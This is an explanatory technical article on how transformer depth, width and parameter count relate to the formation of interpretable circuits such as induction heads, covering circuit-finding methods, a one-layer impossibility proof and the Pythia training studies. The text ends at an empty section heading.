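# Model size and the formation of circuits in transformers

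## Circuits, model size and three meanings of minimum size

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes a stretch of text and produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. Training adjusts its numerical weights, or parameters, until those probabilities fit a large body of writing. Inside a trained transformer, researchers often find circuits, which are small groups of parts that together do one recognisable job, such as repeating a phrase from earlier in the text. Transformers range from two-layer toy models to systems with hundreds of billions of parameters. It is not obvious how size affects which circuits form, when they form in training and how reliably they form, or how small a model can be and still have a given ability. "Size" can mean several different quantities, so this section first describes the parts of a transformer.

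### Inside a transformer

A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in a table called the embedding. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. It treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, and later layers can use whatever earlier layers added. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

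Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head computes three shorter vectors from the vector at each position, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of every token up to and including the current one, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the value vectors, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the current token's stream. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the information comes from, and the values and output matrix determine what information is added. The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the vector there, usually to four times its length, applies a simple non-linear function and shrinks it back.

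Depth, the number of layers, limits how many steps can follow one another. All the heads in a layer run in parallel, so a head can build on another head's result only if that head is in an earlier layer. Width, the length of the vector that each token carries, limits how much the stream can hold at once. A single head uses only a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 numbers.

### Counting parameters

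Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the standard estimate. In a model of width *d*, the matrices that produce queries, keys and values for one layer hold 3*d*² weights, and the output matrix holds another *d*². The MLP has one matrix that expands the vector from *d* to 4*d* and one that shrinks it again, which makes 8*d*². That comes to 12*d*² per layer, and for the whole stack:

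$$N \approx 12 \times \text{depth} \times \text{width}^2$$

The number of heads drops out because the heads in a layer normally split the layer's width, so doubling the number of heads halves the width of each.

GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, makes a convenient example. The documentation page Hugging Face's *GPT-2* lists 12 layers, a width of 768, 12 heads per layer, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and room for 1,024 positions. The layers hold 12 × 12 × 768², or about 84.9 million weights. The embedding needs a vector of 768 numbers for each token and each position, which adds 39.4 million. The sum is 124.3 million, and the model card from Hugging Face gives 124 million. (An older figure of 117 million still turns up for the same model, for instance in Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for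 In-Context Learning?*)

The formula squares width but not depth, so models with similar parameter counts can have very different shapes. Kaplan and colleagues compared a model of 6 layers and width 4,288 with one of 48 layers and width 1,600, which have about 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters by the formula. After a small correction for the difference in parameter count, the shallow model's loss, the standard measure of prediction error, was within 3% of the deep model's. They concluded that shape hardly affects loss within a wide range, except in models with fewer than two layers or extreme proportions. But loss here is an average over ordinary text, and two models can have the same average even if one has too few layers for a particular task. We can therefore infer little about a model's circuits from its parameter count alone.

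### How researchers find and test a circuit

Researchers look for a circuit by treating the model as a graph. The heads and MLPs are the nodes, and an edge joins two nodes when the later one uses what the earlier one added to the residual stream. A circuit is a small subset of these nodes and edges that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on one task.

The most famous example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model should continue with "Mary", and its score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

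Researchers mainly use two operations to study circuits. Ablation removes a part's contribution to see what the model loses. Setting the part's output to zero is a crude way to do this, because later parts may depend on its usual average. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the output with its mean over similar sentences. This removes the information about which name an attention head was carrying but keeps the information that it was carrying a name.

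In patching, a researcher runs the model on the normal sentence and on a corrupted one, in which Mary is the giver and "John" is the right answer, then copies the output of a single part from one run into the other. If a value from the corrupted run removes the preference for "Mary" in the normal run, the normal run depended on that part. If a value from the normal run restores the preference for "Mary" in the corrupted run, that part carries enough information to change the answer.

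Automated methods apply this kind of test, or a fast approximation of it, to every edge in the graph. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) ranked edges by estimated importance and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the full model's performance.

A candidate circuit then has to pass a faithfulness test. In the version Tigges and colleagues used, the model runs on the normal sentence while every edge outside the circuit carries values from the corrupted sentence. Most of the model is now working from the wrong story. If the output is still "Mary", the circuit is faithful. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) expresses faithfulness as a ratio, with *m* for the score on the task:

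$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}$$

A value of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. Wang and colleagues used a simpler comparison of raw scores. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 on their sentences, and their circuit, which contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, scored 0.46 lower, or 87% of the full model's score.

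A faithful circuit is not quite a complete explanation, because it can omit parts that the model would use under other conditions. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that copy the correct name to the output, the score dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the full model score differently. The worst sets left a gap of 3.09, most of the original score.

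A model can also have more than one circuit for the same task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five models a copying task. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again, after which the model should produce the target. They ran the same search algorithm repeatedly, changing only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits had different edges but worked on each other's inputs. In every model but the smallest, a core shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Different-looking circuits in a small and a large model are therefore weak evidence, on their own, that the models solve the task differently.

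### Two measures of in-context learning

Much of the argument about model size concerns in-context learning, in which a model uses the text of its prompt to improve at a prediction or task, without any change to its weights. Researchers measure it in two ways.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*) measured how much a model gains from extra context by comparing its loss at two positions in a text. Loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. Later tokens are easier to predict because more text precedes them. The score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts, so a more negative score means the model gained more from the extra context. They call the two positions somewhat arbitrary and report that other choices lead to the same conclusions.

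The other measure is few-shot accuracy, which is accuracy on a task that the prompt demonstrates. Yin and Steinhardt put ten solved examples in the prompt, followed by a new input, and counted how often the model gave the right answer. A prompt might pair ten English words with their French translations and end with an eleventh English word.

Yin and Steinhardt found that ablating one group of heads can damage few-shot accuracy and barely change the loss score, and that the reverse also happens. They recommend calling the loss score "token-loss difference" to keep the two measures separate. Anyone who reports the model size at which in-context learning appears has to specify which one they measured.

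### The Pythia models

Comparing model sizes is hard when the models also differ in their training data. To avoid this problem, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained open models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same public collection of English text in the same order, for about 300 billion tokens each. They saved 154 checkpoints, or copies of the weights, for every model: one before training, ten during the first 512 steps and one every 1,000 steps after that. A researcher can therefore date the appearance of a circuit to within 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens.

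The family now also includes models of 14 and 31 million parameters. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each run had a different seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and, here, the order of the data. The extra runs let researchers separate the effect of size from chance, but only for models of up to 410 million parameters.

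The shapes below come from Biderman and colleagues and, for the two smallest models, from the model card for *pythia-160m-seed1* from EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia. The last column gives the result of the formula above.

| Model | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | 12 × depth × width² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 6 | 128 | 4 | 1.2 million |
| 31M | 6 | 256 | 8 | 4.7 million |
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 18.9 million |
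| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 84.9 million |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 302 million |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 805 million |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 1.2 billion |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 2.5 billion |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 6.4 billion |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 11.3 billion |

Pythia model names are a poor guide to architecture. Pythia-160M has the same depth, width and number of heads as GPT-2 small. It has more parameters because Pythia uses separate matrices to look up input tokens and to score output tokens, while GPT-2 uses one matrix for both. In Pythia-70M, these vocabulary matrices hold nearly three quarters of the parameters, and Biderman and colleagues advise leaving them out when measuring size. The three smallest models all have six layers, so they differ mainly in width. The 1B model has fewer layers than the 410M model and 128 heads in total, compared with 384. From the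 410M to the 1B model, a trend that follows parameter count should therefore move in the opposite direction from one that follows depth.

### Three meanings of minimum size

Asking how small a model can be is ambiguous in the same way as asking for the smallest suitcase that will hold a week's clothes. The answer could be the smallest case the clothes would fit into with the best possible folding, whether or not anyone ever finds that folding. It could be the smallest case that somebody has actually managed to pack them into. Or, if a shop sells small, medium and large cases, it could be the smallest of those that closes when packed in the usual way.

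The representational minimum is the smallest model for which some setting of the weights performs the task. Studying it doesn't require training a model. Writing working weights by hand gives an upper bound on the minimum, and proving that no weights could work at a given size gives a lower bound.

The trained minimum is the smallest model that anyone has trained to do the task. It can fall when someone finds a better training method, but never below the representational minimum.

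The observed threshold is the size at which a capability first appears in a given family of models trained in a given way. It depends on which sizes the family includes and what score counts as success. On the copying task of Bayat Makou and colleagues, for example, Pythia-70M got between 30% and 67% right, while the four larger models tested, from 160M to 1.4B, all reached at least 92.9%. With a pass mark of 90%, the observed threshold is 160M. This does not show that copying needs 160 million parameters, because Elhage and colleagues found heads that copy in this way in toy models with two attention layers and no MLPs. Depth, width and the number of heads also all change between 70M and 160M, so which of them the smaller model had too little of cannot be inferred from the threshold.

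There are four competing views of how size and circuits are related. The first is that a model with too few layers cannot form certain circuits, however wide it is. The second, which Tigges and colleagues support, is that the same circuits form at every size and after roughly the same amount of training. The third, suggested by Yin and Steinhardt's results, is that larger models come to rely on different circuits for the same task. The fourth is that many apparent size thresholds result from how researchers score the task or from chance differences between training runs.

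## The view that depth sets a hard limit: why one layer cannot form an induction head

The best-understood case of a hard depth limit involves a simple skill, continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, "Dursley" is a good guess for what follows. Transformers make this guess with an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The induction head relies on a previous-token head, which records at each position which token came just before. The induction head needs that record before it runs, so the previous-token head must be in an earlier layer.

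Two layers are therefore enough, but this doesn't yet show that one is too few, because a very wide single layer might reach the same answer another way.

### The circuit on a five-token string

In the string K R F M K, each letter stands for an arbitrary token. The last token, K, appeared once before and R followed it, so the model should predict R next.

At first, the residual stream at each position encodes only that position and its token. In the first layer, the previous-token head attends almost entirely to the position one step back, whatever token is there. It copies that token's identity into an unused part of the current position's stream.

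| Position | Token | Tag after the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | none |
| 2 | R | "after K" |
| 3 | F | "after R" |
| 4 | M | "after F" |
| 5 | K | "after M" |

In the second layer, the induction head at position 5 computes its query from the current token, K, and its keys from the tags. Only the tag at position 2 matches, so nearly all the attention goes there. The value comes from the token at that position, R, rather than from its tag, so the head copies R to position 5 and raises R's logit.

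Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the later head computes its keys from an earlier head's output. The procedure does not depend on which tokens K and R are. To check this, they gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which tokens usually follow which does not help. The induction heads still attended to the right positions.

The strings K R F M K and F R K M K differ only in that the first K and the F have changed places, but the right answer is R for the first string and M for the second. A head's score for a position depends only on the key there and the current query, and without an earlier layer these contain only the two tokens and their positions. R is at position 2 and M at position 4 in both strings, and both strings end in K, so the head must give R the same score in both, and likewise M. If it favours R in the first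 string, where R is right, it also favours R in the second, where R is wrong. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the token to copy and the current token start out with no information in common.

Muşat and colleagues also identified the mechanism from the weights of a small trained model with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. They multiplied the query and key matrices by the embeddings to get the attention score for every possible pair of tokens and positions. Apart from some noise, the first layer's large scores all linked a position to the one before it. The second layer's large scores linked the current token to positions where the first layer had fetched the same token.

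A transformer can form an induction head in at least one other way. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of what they call a pointer-arithmetic mechanism. In the sequence K R F M K, a head in an earlier layer would match the final K with the first K and copy the first K's position, 1. A head in a later layer would turn the 1 into a 2 and attend to position 2, where R is. This version changes the query instead of the keys, but it still takes two successive attention steps.

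### What trained one-layer models do instead

Elhage and colleagues analyzed attention-only models (models without MLPs) with one and two layers. They showed that a one-layer model amounts to a large set of lookup tables. One table predicts the next token from the current token alone. Each head adds a table of skip-trigrams, which are triples of an earlier token, the current token, and a next token that the first two make more likely.

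One-layer models can copy tokens from the context. By a measure based on the eigenvalues of each head's weights, 10 of the 12 heads in one such model were mainly copying. But these heads copy a token only to places where the training data make it plausible. If the name "Ralph" has appeared as a single token and the text now contains the fragment "R", a head can attend back to the name and raise the probability of "alph". In the sequence K R F M K, such a head could make R, F and M more likely, since all of them have appeared, but it cannot single out R as the token that followed the first K.

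The tables also force some odd mistakes. A head's attention depends on the earlier token and the current one, and what it adds depends on the earlier token and the next one. Roughly, it has to represent a function of three tokens as a product of two functions of two tokens:

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$$

If a single head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their models.

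In the two-layer model, most heads still worked like skip-trigram tables. The exceptions were one first-layer head that attended mostly to the previous token and several induction heads in the second layer, which computed their keys from the first-layer head's output.

However, a trained model without induction heads is weak evidence about what is possible, because training may have missed a solution. A normal transformer also has an MLP after the attention heads, which could in principle combine "K is at position 1" and "R is at position 2" if the heads delivered both facts.

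### The lower bound for one layer

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a single layer would have to be enormous to do this on long inputs. In their version of the task, the model must output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token, or a special symbol if there is no earlier copy. Let a one-layer transformer have *h* heads, width *m* and *p* bits of precision for each number it computes with. If it solves the task for inputs of length *n*, even with only three different symbols, then

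$$h \times m \times p = \Omega(n)$$

The Ω means that the product must grow at least in proportion to *n*. Two layers can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and a precision that grows only like log *n*, as long as there are no more different tokens than positions. Increasing *n* from a thousand to a million multiplies the one-layer requirement by a thousand but only doubles log *n*, from about 10 to about 20 in base 2.

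The theorem holds for any embeddings and position encodings, and for any function the model applies to the attention output at each position. A bigger MLP therefore doesn't ease the bottleneck, which is how much information the heads can bring to one position.

### The proof, as a game between Alice and Bob

The proof uses a game called INDEX. Alice has a list *f* of *k* bits, and Bob has a number *i\** between 1 and *k*. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing his number, and Bob must then name the bit at place *i\** in her list.

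Her message needs at least *k* bits. With fewer, there are more lists than messages, so she would have to send the same message for two different lists. If Bob's number is a place where those lists differ, he gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one.

Sanford and colleagues showed that a one-layer model that solves the induction task would give Alice and Bob a way to play. The two players' symbols alternate in one sequence, starting with Bob's. Alice's symbols are her bits. Bob's are all 0, except for a question mark just before Alice's bit number *i\**. A final question mark ends the sequence, so its length is *n* = 2*k* + 1. If *f* = (1, 0, 1, 1) and *i\** = 3, they get:

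| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ? | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| Known to | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | both |

The last symbol is a question mark. The only earlier question mark is at position 5, and a 1 follows it, so a model that solves the task outputs 1 at position 9. This 1 is Alice's third bit, which Bob has to name.

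Bob can't run the model himself, because he doesn't know Alice's bits. But he doesn't need them one by one. At position 9, each head outputs a weighted average over the nine positions. The weight and value for any position depend only on the symbol there, the position number and the final question mark, so Alice can work out her four positions alone and Bob can work out the other five. For each head, Alice sends the weighted average of her values, *r*, and the logarithm of her total weight, *s*. Bob has his own weighted sum of values, *B*, and his own total weight, *Z*. He combines them:

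$$\text{head output} = \frac{e^{s} r + B}{e^{s} + Z}$$

He then adds up the heads, applies the rest of the model and reads off the answer.

For each head, *r* is a list of *m* numbers and *s* is one more. Sanford and colleagues showed that rounding each of them to 3*p* binary places keeps Bob's error small enough. The whole message therefore takes at most *C* × *hmp* bits, where *C* is a fixed constant. It needs at least *k* bits, which gives the theorem:

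$$hmp \ge \frac{k}{C} = \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

A toy head shows how a small model can fail. Suppose the head gives every position the same weight, and the value is 1 for the symbol 1 and 0 for the symbol 0. Alice's list (1, 0, 1, 1) then averages to 3/4, and so does (1, 1, 0, 1). The third bit is 1 in the first list and 0 in the second, but Bob gets the same message for both, so he must get that bit wrong for one of them.

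The head could avoid this by giving Alice's four positions weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Her average is then (8 + 2 + 1)/15 = 11/15, and each of the 16 possible lists has its own average. But with *k* bits, neighboring averages are only 1/(2ᵏ − 1) apart, so distinguishing them takes about *k* bits of precision. The model could instead keep each bit in its own coordinate, which takes a width of about *k*, or use a separate head for each bit, which takes *k* heads. It can also combine these methods, but its heads, width and precision must together still provide room for about *k* bits.

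The argument doesn't apply to a second layer, because the first layer has already tagged every position. The key at position 6 now contains the information that a question mark came before it. Bob holds that information, so Alice can no longer work out her share in advance, and her single message can't replace the model.

### Writing the two-layer weights by hand

To show that two layers are enough, it helps to write down weights that work. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, did this with one head per layer. They treated each weight matrix as a memory that stores pairs of vectors. If the vectors are long and random, any two of them are nearly perpendicular, so a matrix can store many pairs as a sum of products with little interference. Three matrices do the main work:

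$$W_1=\sum_t p_t\,p_{t-1}^{\top}\qquad W_2=\sum_k e_k\,(Te_k)^{\top}\qquad W_3=\sum_k u_k\,(Ve_k)^{\top}$$

Here *pₜ* is the vector for position *t*, and *eₖ* is the embedding of token *k*. *W*₁ gives a high attention score when the query comes from position *t* and the key comes from position *t* − 1, which makes a previous-token head. After attending to token *k*, this head writes the tag *Teₖ*. *W*₂ gives a high score when the query comes from the current token and the key comes from that token's tag. The second head carries token *k* as *Veₖ*, and *W*₃ turns this into *uₖ*, the vector that raises the logit of *k*.

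This means the representational minimum is at most two layers deep. The width can also be small if there are few symbols. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) constructs weights for a similar task that need a width of only three times the number of symbols, with one slot each for the token, the tag and the output. For three symbols, the width is nine.

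### Training one-layer and deeper models on the same task

Bietti and colleagues then trained models on sequences that mix general patterns with facts true of one sequence only. Each sequence has 256 characters, drawn from a set of 65, and the characters generally follow one another as they do in Shakespeare. The exceptions are a few trigger characters, each always followed by one character chosen at random for that sequence. For example, "a" might always be followed by "s" in one sequence and by "m" in the next. Nothing earlier in the sequence shows the pairing when a trigger first appears, so accuracy is measured from its second appearance.

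A two-layer transformer with one head per layer reached over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same characters in every sequence, and 95% when the triggers varied between sequences. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%. This is far better than guessing among 65 characters, probably because a character that always follows a trigger appears unusually often, and a single layer can pick out frequent characters. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the one-layer model does worse because it is difficult to relate three tokens with one attention layer, which also produces "keep … in bay".

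Edelman and colleagues removed the general patterns altogether. Each of their sequences comes from a fresh Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. There are usually two or three symbols and 100 tokens. To predict well, the model has to count what followed earlier copies of the current symbol. If symbol *i* has appeared *Nᵢ* times with a successor, and that successor was *j* on *cᵢⱼ* occasions, the best estimate with *k* possible symbols is

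$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

With two symbols, if *a* has appeared four times and *b* followed it three times, the estimate for *b* after the next *a* is 4/6. An induction head can do this counting by spreading its attention over every token that followed an earlier copy of the current token.

The two-layer models learned in stages. They first predicted all symbols equally, then predicted each symbol according to how common it was in the sequence, and after a long plateau switched quickly to the right method. All ten runs, each with a different seed, went through these stages, though the switch came at different times. The one-layer models learned to count how common each symbol was but got no further. Training them eight times longer, adding MLPs, or changing the position encoding made no notable difference.

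*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) uses random vectors as tokens instead of symbols, so the model has no vocabulary to memorise. The final vector correlates with one earlier vector at a random position, and the model must output a transformed version of the vector right after that earlier one. Gonon and colleagues trained models with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers, a width of 288 and 9 heads per layer. In every model with two or more layers, a previous-token head and an induction head appeared just as the loss dropped, with the previous-token head always in the earlier layer. The one-layer model moved somewhat towards forming each kind of head but never solved the task.

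The same thing happens with ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues trained a one-layer model of width 768 on about 10 billion tokens, and it never formed an induction head, while all their deeper models did.

Several of these experiments also show that the two halves of the circuit depend on each other during training. A previous-token head is of little use until a later head can use its tags. When Bietti and colleagues froze parts of a simplified two-layer model for the first 300 steps, its attention learned nothing until the second layer's output matrix had been trained. After that, the second layer's attention was easier to learn if it was learned before the first layer's. Edelman and colleagues saw the same order in a simplified model, but less clearly in the full transformer.

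### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about longer inputs than the experiments used. A single layer with the proportions of GPT-2 small has 12 heads that each carry 64 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the heads can bring about 12,300 bits to one position. For the proof to apply, Alice's list would have to be longer than that, which requires an input of at least 25,000 tokens, while GPT-2 has room for only 1,024. The extra bits for rounding raise the required length further.

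The experiments with Markov chains, Shakespeare's characters and Gaussian vectors mostly used inputs of between 8 and 256 tokens. The theorem doesn't rule out one-layer success at those lengths, because a wide enough layer could in principle pack the whole input into one position and use a large MLP to compute the answer. The one-layer models still failed. For short inputs, we have good evidence that two layers is the minimum depth at which training produces an induction head, but no proof that a single layer can't represent one.

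The theorem also applies only to models that get every input right, so it does not rule out the 55% that Bietti and colleagues measured, or even a much higher score. And it covers only a single look-up. In a k-hop task, where each look-up starts from the result of the last one, the same question arises for models with more layers.

The assumption that matters most is about the keys. In standard attention, the key at a position in the first layer depends on that position and the token there, and on nothing else. Olsson and colleagues changed exactly this in what they call the smeared-key architecture. Each head gets one extra trainable number, α, and mixes each key with the key before it:

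$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The function σ turns α into a fraction between 0 and 1. If training pushes that fraction close to 0, then in the sequence K R F M K, the key at position 2 is almost entirely the key of K, while the value there is still that of R. The final K matches that key and the head copies R, so a single head in a single layer can perform induction.

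With this change, one-layer models formed induction heads and showed the improvement in in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack. The two-layer models showed the same improvement earlier in training than they had with ordinary keys.

The proof fails for these models because the key at position 6 in Alice and Bob's sequence now includes Bob's question mark from position 5. Alice can't compute the weight for her own bit without knowing where Bob's question mark is. She could assume that all of Bob's symbols are 0 and let him correct the one position where this is false, but to do that he would need to know her bit there, which is what he is trying to find out.

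The smeared key is in effect a previous-token head built into the layer by hand. Gonon and colleagues use the same equivalence in their theory, replacing a perfect previous-token head with keys shifted by one position. So the limit is on how many successive moves information can make between positions, and the number of layers measures this only when the attention is standard. Olsson and colleagues tried smeared keys only in one- and two-layer models, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions about large models from the result.

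## The view that the same circuits form at every size

Once a model has the two layers that an induction head needs, extra size might only improve the circuits it already has, without adding new kinds. Researchers have tested this for induction heads in models from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and for a few other circuits over a narrower range. In these tests, the same kinds of heads formed in small and large models after broadly similar amounts of training.

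### Induction heads across a thousandfold range of sizes

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, one run each. Most were small, with one to six layers and a width of 768, and only some of these had MLPs. Six were general-purpose models from the AI company Anthropic, in which depth and width grow together. The smallest of the six has 4 layers and 13 million parameters outside its embeddings, and the largest has 40 layers and 13 billion.

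Training loss usually falls fast at first and then more and more slowly. In every model with more than one layer, the curve also had a bump early in training, where the loss briefly began to fall faster again. The bump came after roughly 1 to 3 billion training tokens in the small models and 2.5 to 5 billion in the large ones, and induction heads formed during it. In the same window, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss. With a gap of 0.4 nats, the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

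The change also showed up in individual predictions. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at finishing the name "Dursley" when it came up again. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

After the bump, the gap stayed near 0.4 nats for the rest of training and was about the same in a two-layer model as in the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model still predicts every token better, but it gains most of its lead over the small models within the first ten tokens of a text. After that, all the models improve by about the same amount. Olsson and colleagues call this strange and don't have a full explanation.

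The position of the induction heads did change with size. They were in the last layer of the small attention-only models and mostly in the second-to-last layer of the five- and six-layer models with MLPs. In the models with 24 and 40 layers, most of them were in the first half of the network, so many later layers can build on their output. One head in layer 7 of the 40-layer model copies repeated random tokens, as an induction head should. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, it also attends to the word that should come next in the translation. It doesn't always raise that word's logit directly, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further.

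The case is much weaker for the large models than for the small ones. Olsson and colleagues ablated heads only in the small models, where removing induction heads eliminated much of the gap. They had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each large model, with the number of training steps roughly doubling from one to the next, so changes that happened at different times could look simultaneous. They also point out that larger models have more heads, and that other circuits spanning several layers could form during the same bump. All this evidence concerns the loss score, and few-shot accuracy may depend more on function vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate.

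### What sets the time of formation

A window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens could be a property of transformers or of how one company trained its models. To test this, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the training set-up, mostly using a two-layer model with 50 million parameters. They changed the batch size *B*, the number of stretches of text the model processes before each update of its weights, from 4 to 512. They also changed the context length *C*, the number of tokens in each stretch, from 4 to 2,048. They compared sizes using larger models of 125 and 350 million parameters and Pythia models of up to 7 billion.

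They then fitted an equation for the number of updates *U* before induction heads form, using 35 models and including the parameter count *P*:

$$U = e^{\alpha} B^{\beta} C^{\gamma} P^{\theta}$$

The exponent on *P* was the only one that did not differ significantly from zero, so they dropped it and fitted the rest again:

$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Each update uses *B* × *C* tokens, so multiplying by *BC* gives the number of tokens *N*:

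$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 23% but raises the number of tokens by about 55%. This could explain why studies report such different token counts for the same event, from 64 million to several billion.

The Pythia models are a good check on the equation. They train on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. With the value of 750,000 that Aoyama and colleagues give for *T*, the equation predicts induction heads after about 510 steps, or 1.1 billion tokens. (Their fitted intercept of 13.26 would make *T* about 574,000 and the prediction 0.8 billion.) Tigges and colleagues saw induction heads emerge in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens. The apparent twofold delay may be due to the lack of Pythia checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 (1.1 to 2.1 billion tokens).

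Across all the models, the predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.98 on a logarithmic scale. This does not rule out an effect of model size, because the number of tokens per update ranged from about 500 to 2 million, and over such a range the correlation would stay high even if a large model formed its induction heads in half the time. An exponent that isn't significantly different from zero could also be small but nonzero. A later section covers some evidence that larger models learn certain things earlier.

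The training text had a clearer effect than model size. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, probably because text that short rarely contains the same pair of tokens twice. When Aoyama and colleagues kept batch size and context length fixed and selected text with more repeated pairs, the induction heads became stronger but did not form earlier.

### Four tasks in the Pythia models

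Induction heads are the easiest circuit to find, so they may not be typical. Tigges and colleagues tested the same idea on four tasks that earlier researchers had studied in other models.

| Task | Example prompt | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he |
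| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | 33 or higher |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |

They first measured only behaviour, in models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All of them except Pythia-70M ended training with about the same performance. Beyond a certain size, larger models also learned no faster. All the models learned the pronoun task at roughly the same rate, as did all those from 160M up on the year task. On the name task, the models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models had learning curves more like that of the 160M model.

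Tigges and colleagues next looked for circuits at each checkpoint in models from 70M to 2.8B. They left out the two largest models, which needed too much compute to analyze. Patching every edge separately takes at least one run per edge, and large models have a great many edges, so they used a shortcut called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. For each edge, the method takes the difference between its values on the normal and corrupted sentences and multiplies it by the gradient, which is the rate at which the result changes as the edge's value changes. The gradient at a single point can be misleading, so the method averages it over several points between the two inputs. The number of runs is the same for a model of any size. They limited each circuit to at most 5% of the model's edges.

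They then scored the heads in these circuits on how well they did particular jobs. One type was the successor head, described by Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) in *Successor Heads*, which maps a day, month or number to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday". Gould and colleagues found that successor heads in models of different architectures and sizes rely on a shared set of "mod 10" features, which represent a number by its last digit. This is stronger evidence for a common mechanism than similar behaviour alone, since two heads could both count upwards but represent numbers differently.

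To find successor heads in Pythia, Tigges and colleagues passed the embeddings of numbers, days and months through the first MLP, then a head's value and output matrices, and then the matrix that scores output tokens. A head's score is the share of cases in which the correct successor ranked above every other candidate in the test set.

In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and the models learned the greater-than task immediately afterwards. Successor heads, which help with that task, formed at about the same time. Name-mover heads, which copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the end, formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on the name task. That range spans a fourfold difference, although it looks narrow on a graph that runs to 300 billion tokens. The data are therefore stronger evidence against a large effect of size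 on timing than against a modest one.

Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in order of how often those skills are needed to predict the training text. All the Pythia models read the same text in the same order, so if this is right, they would learn the same skills at similar times. But the shared order could also make their timing more similar than it would be among separately designed models.

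### How the name circuit works

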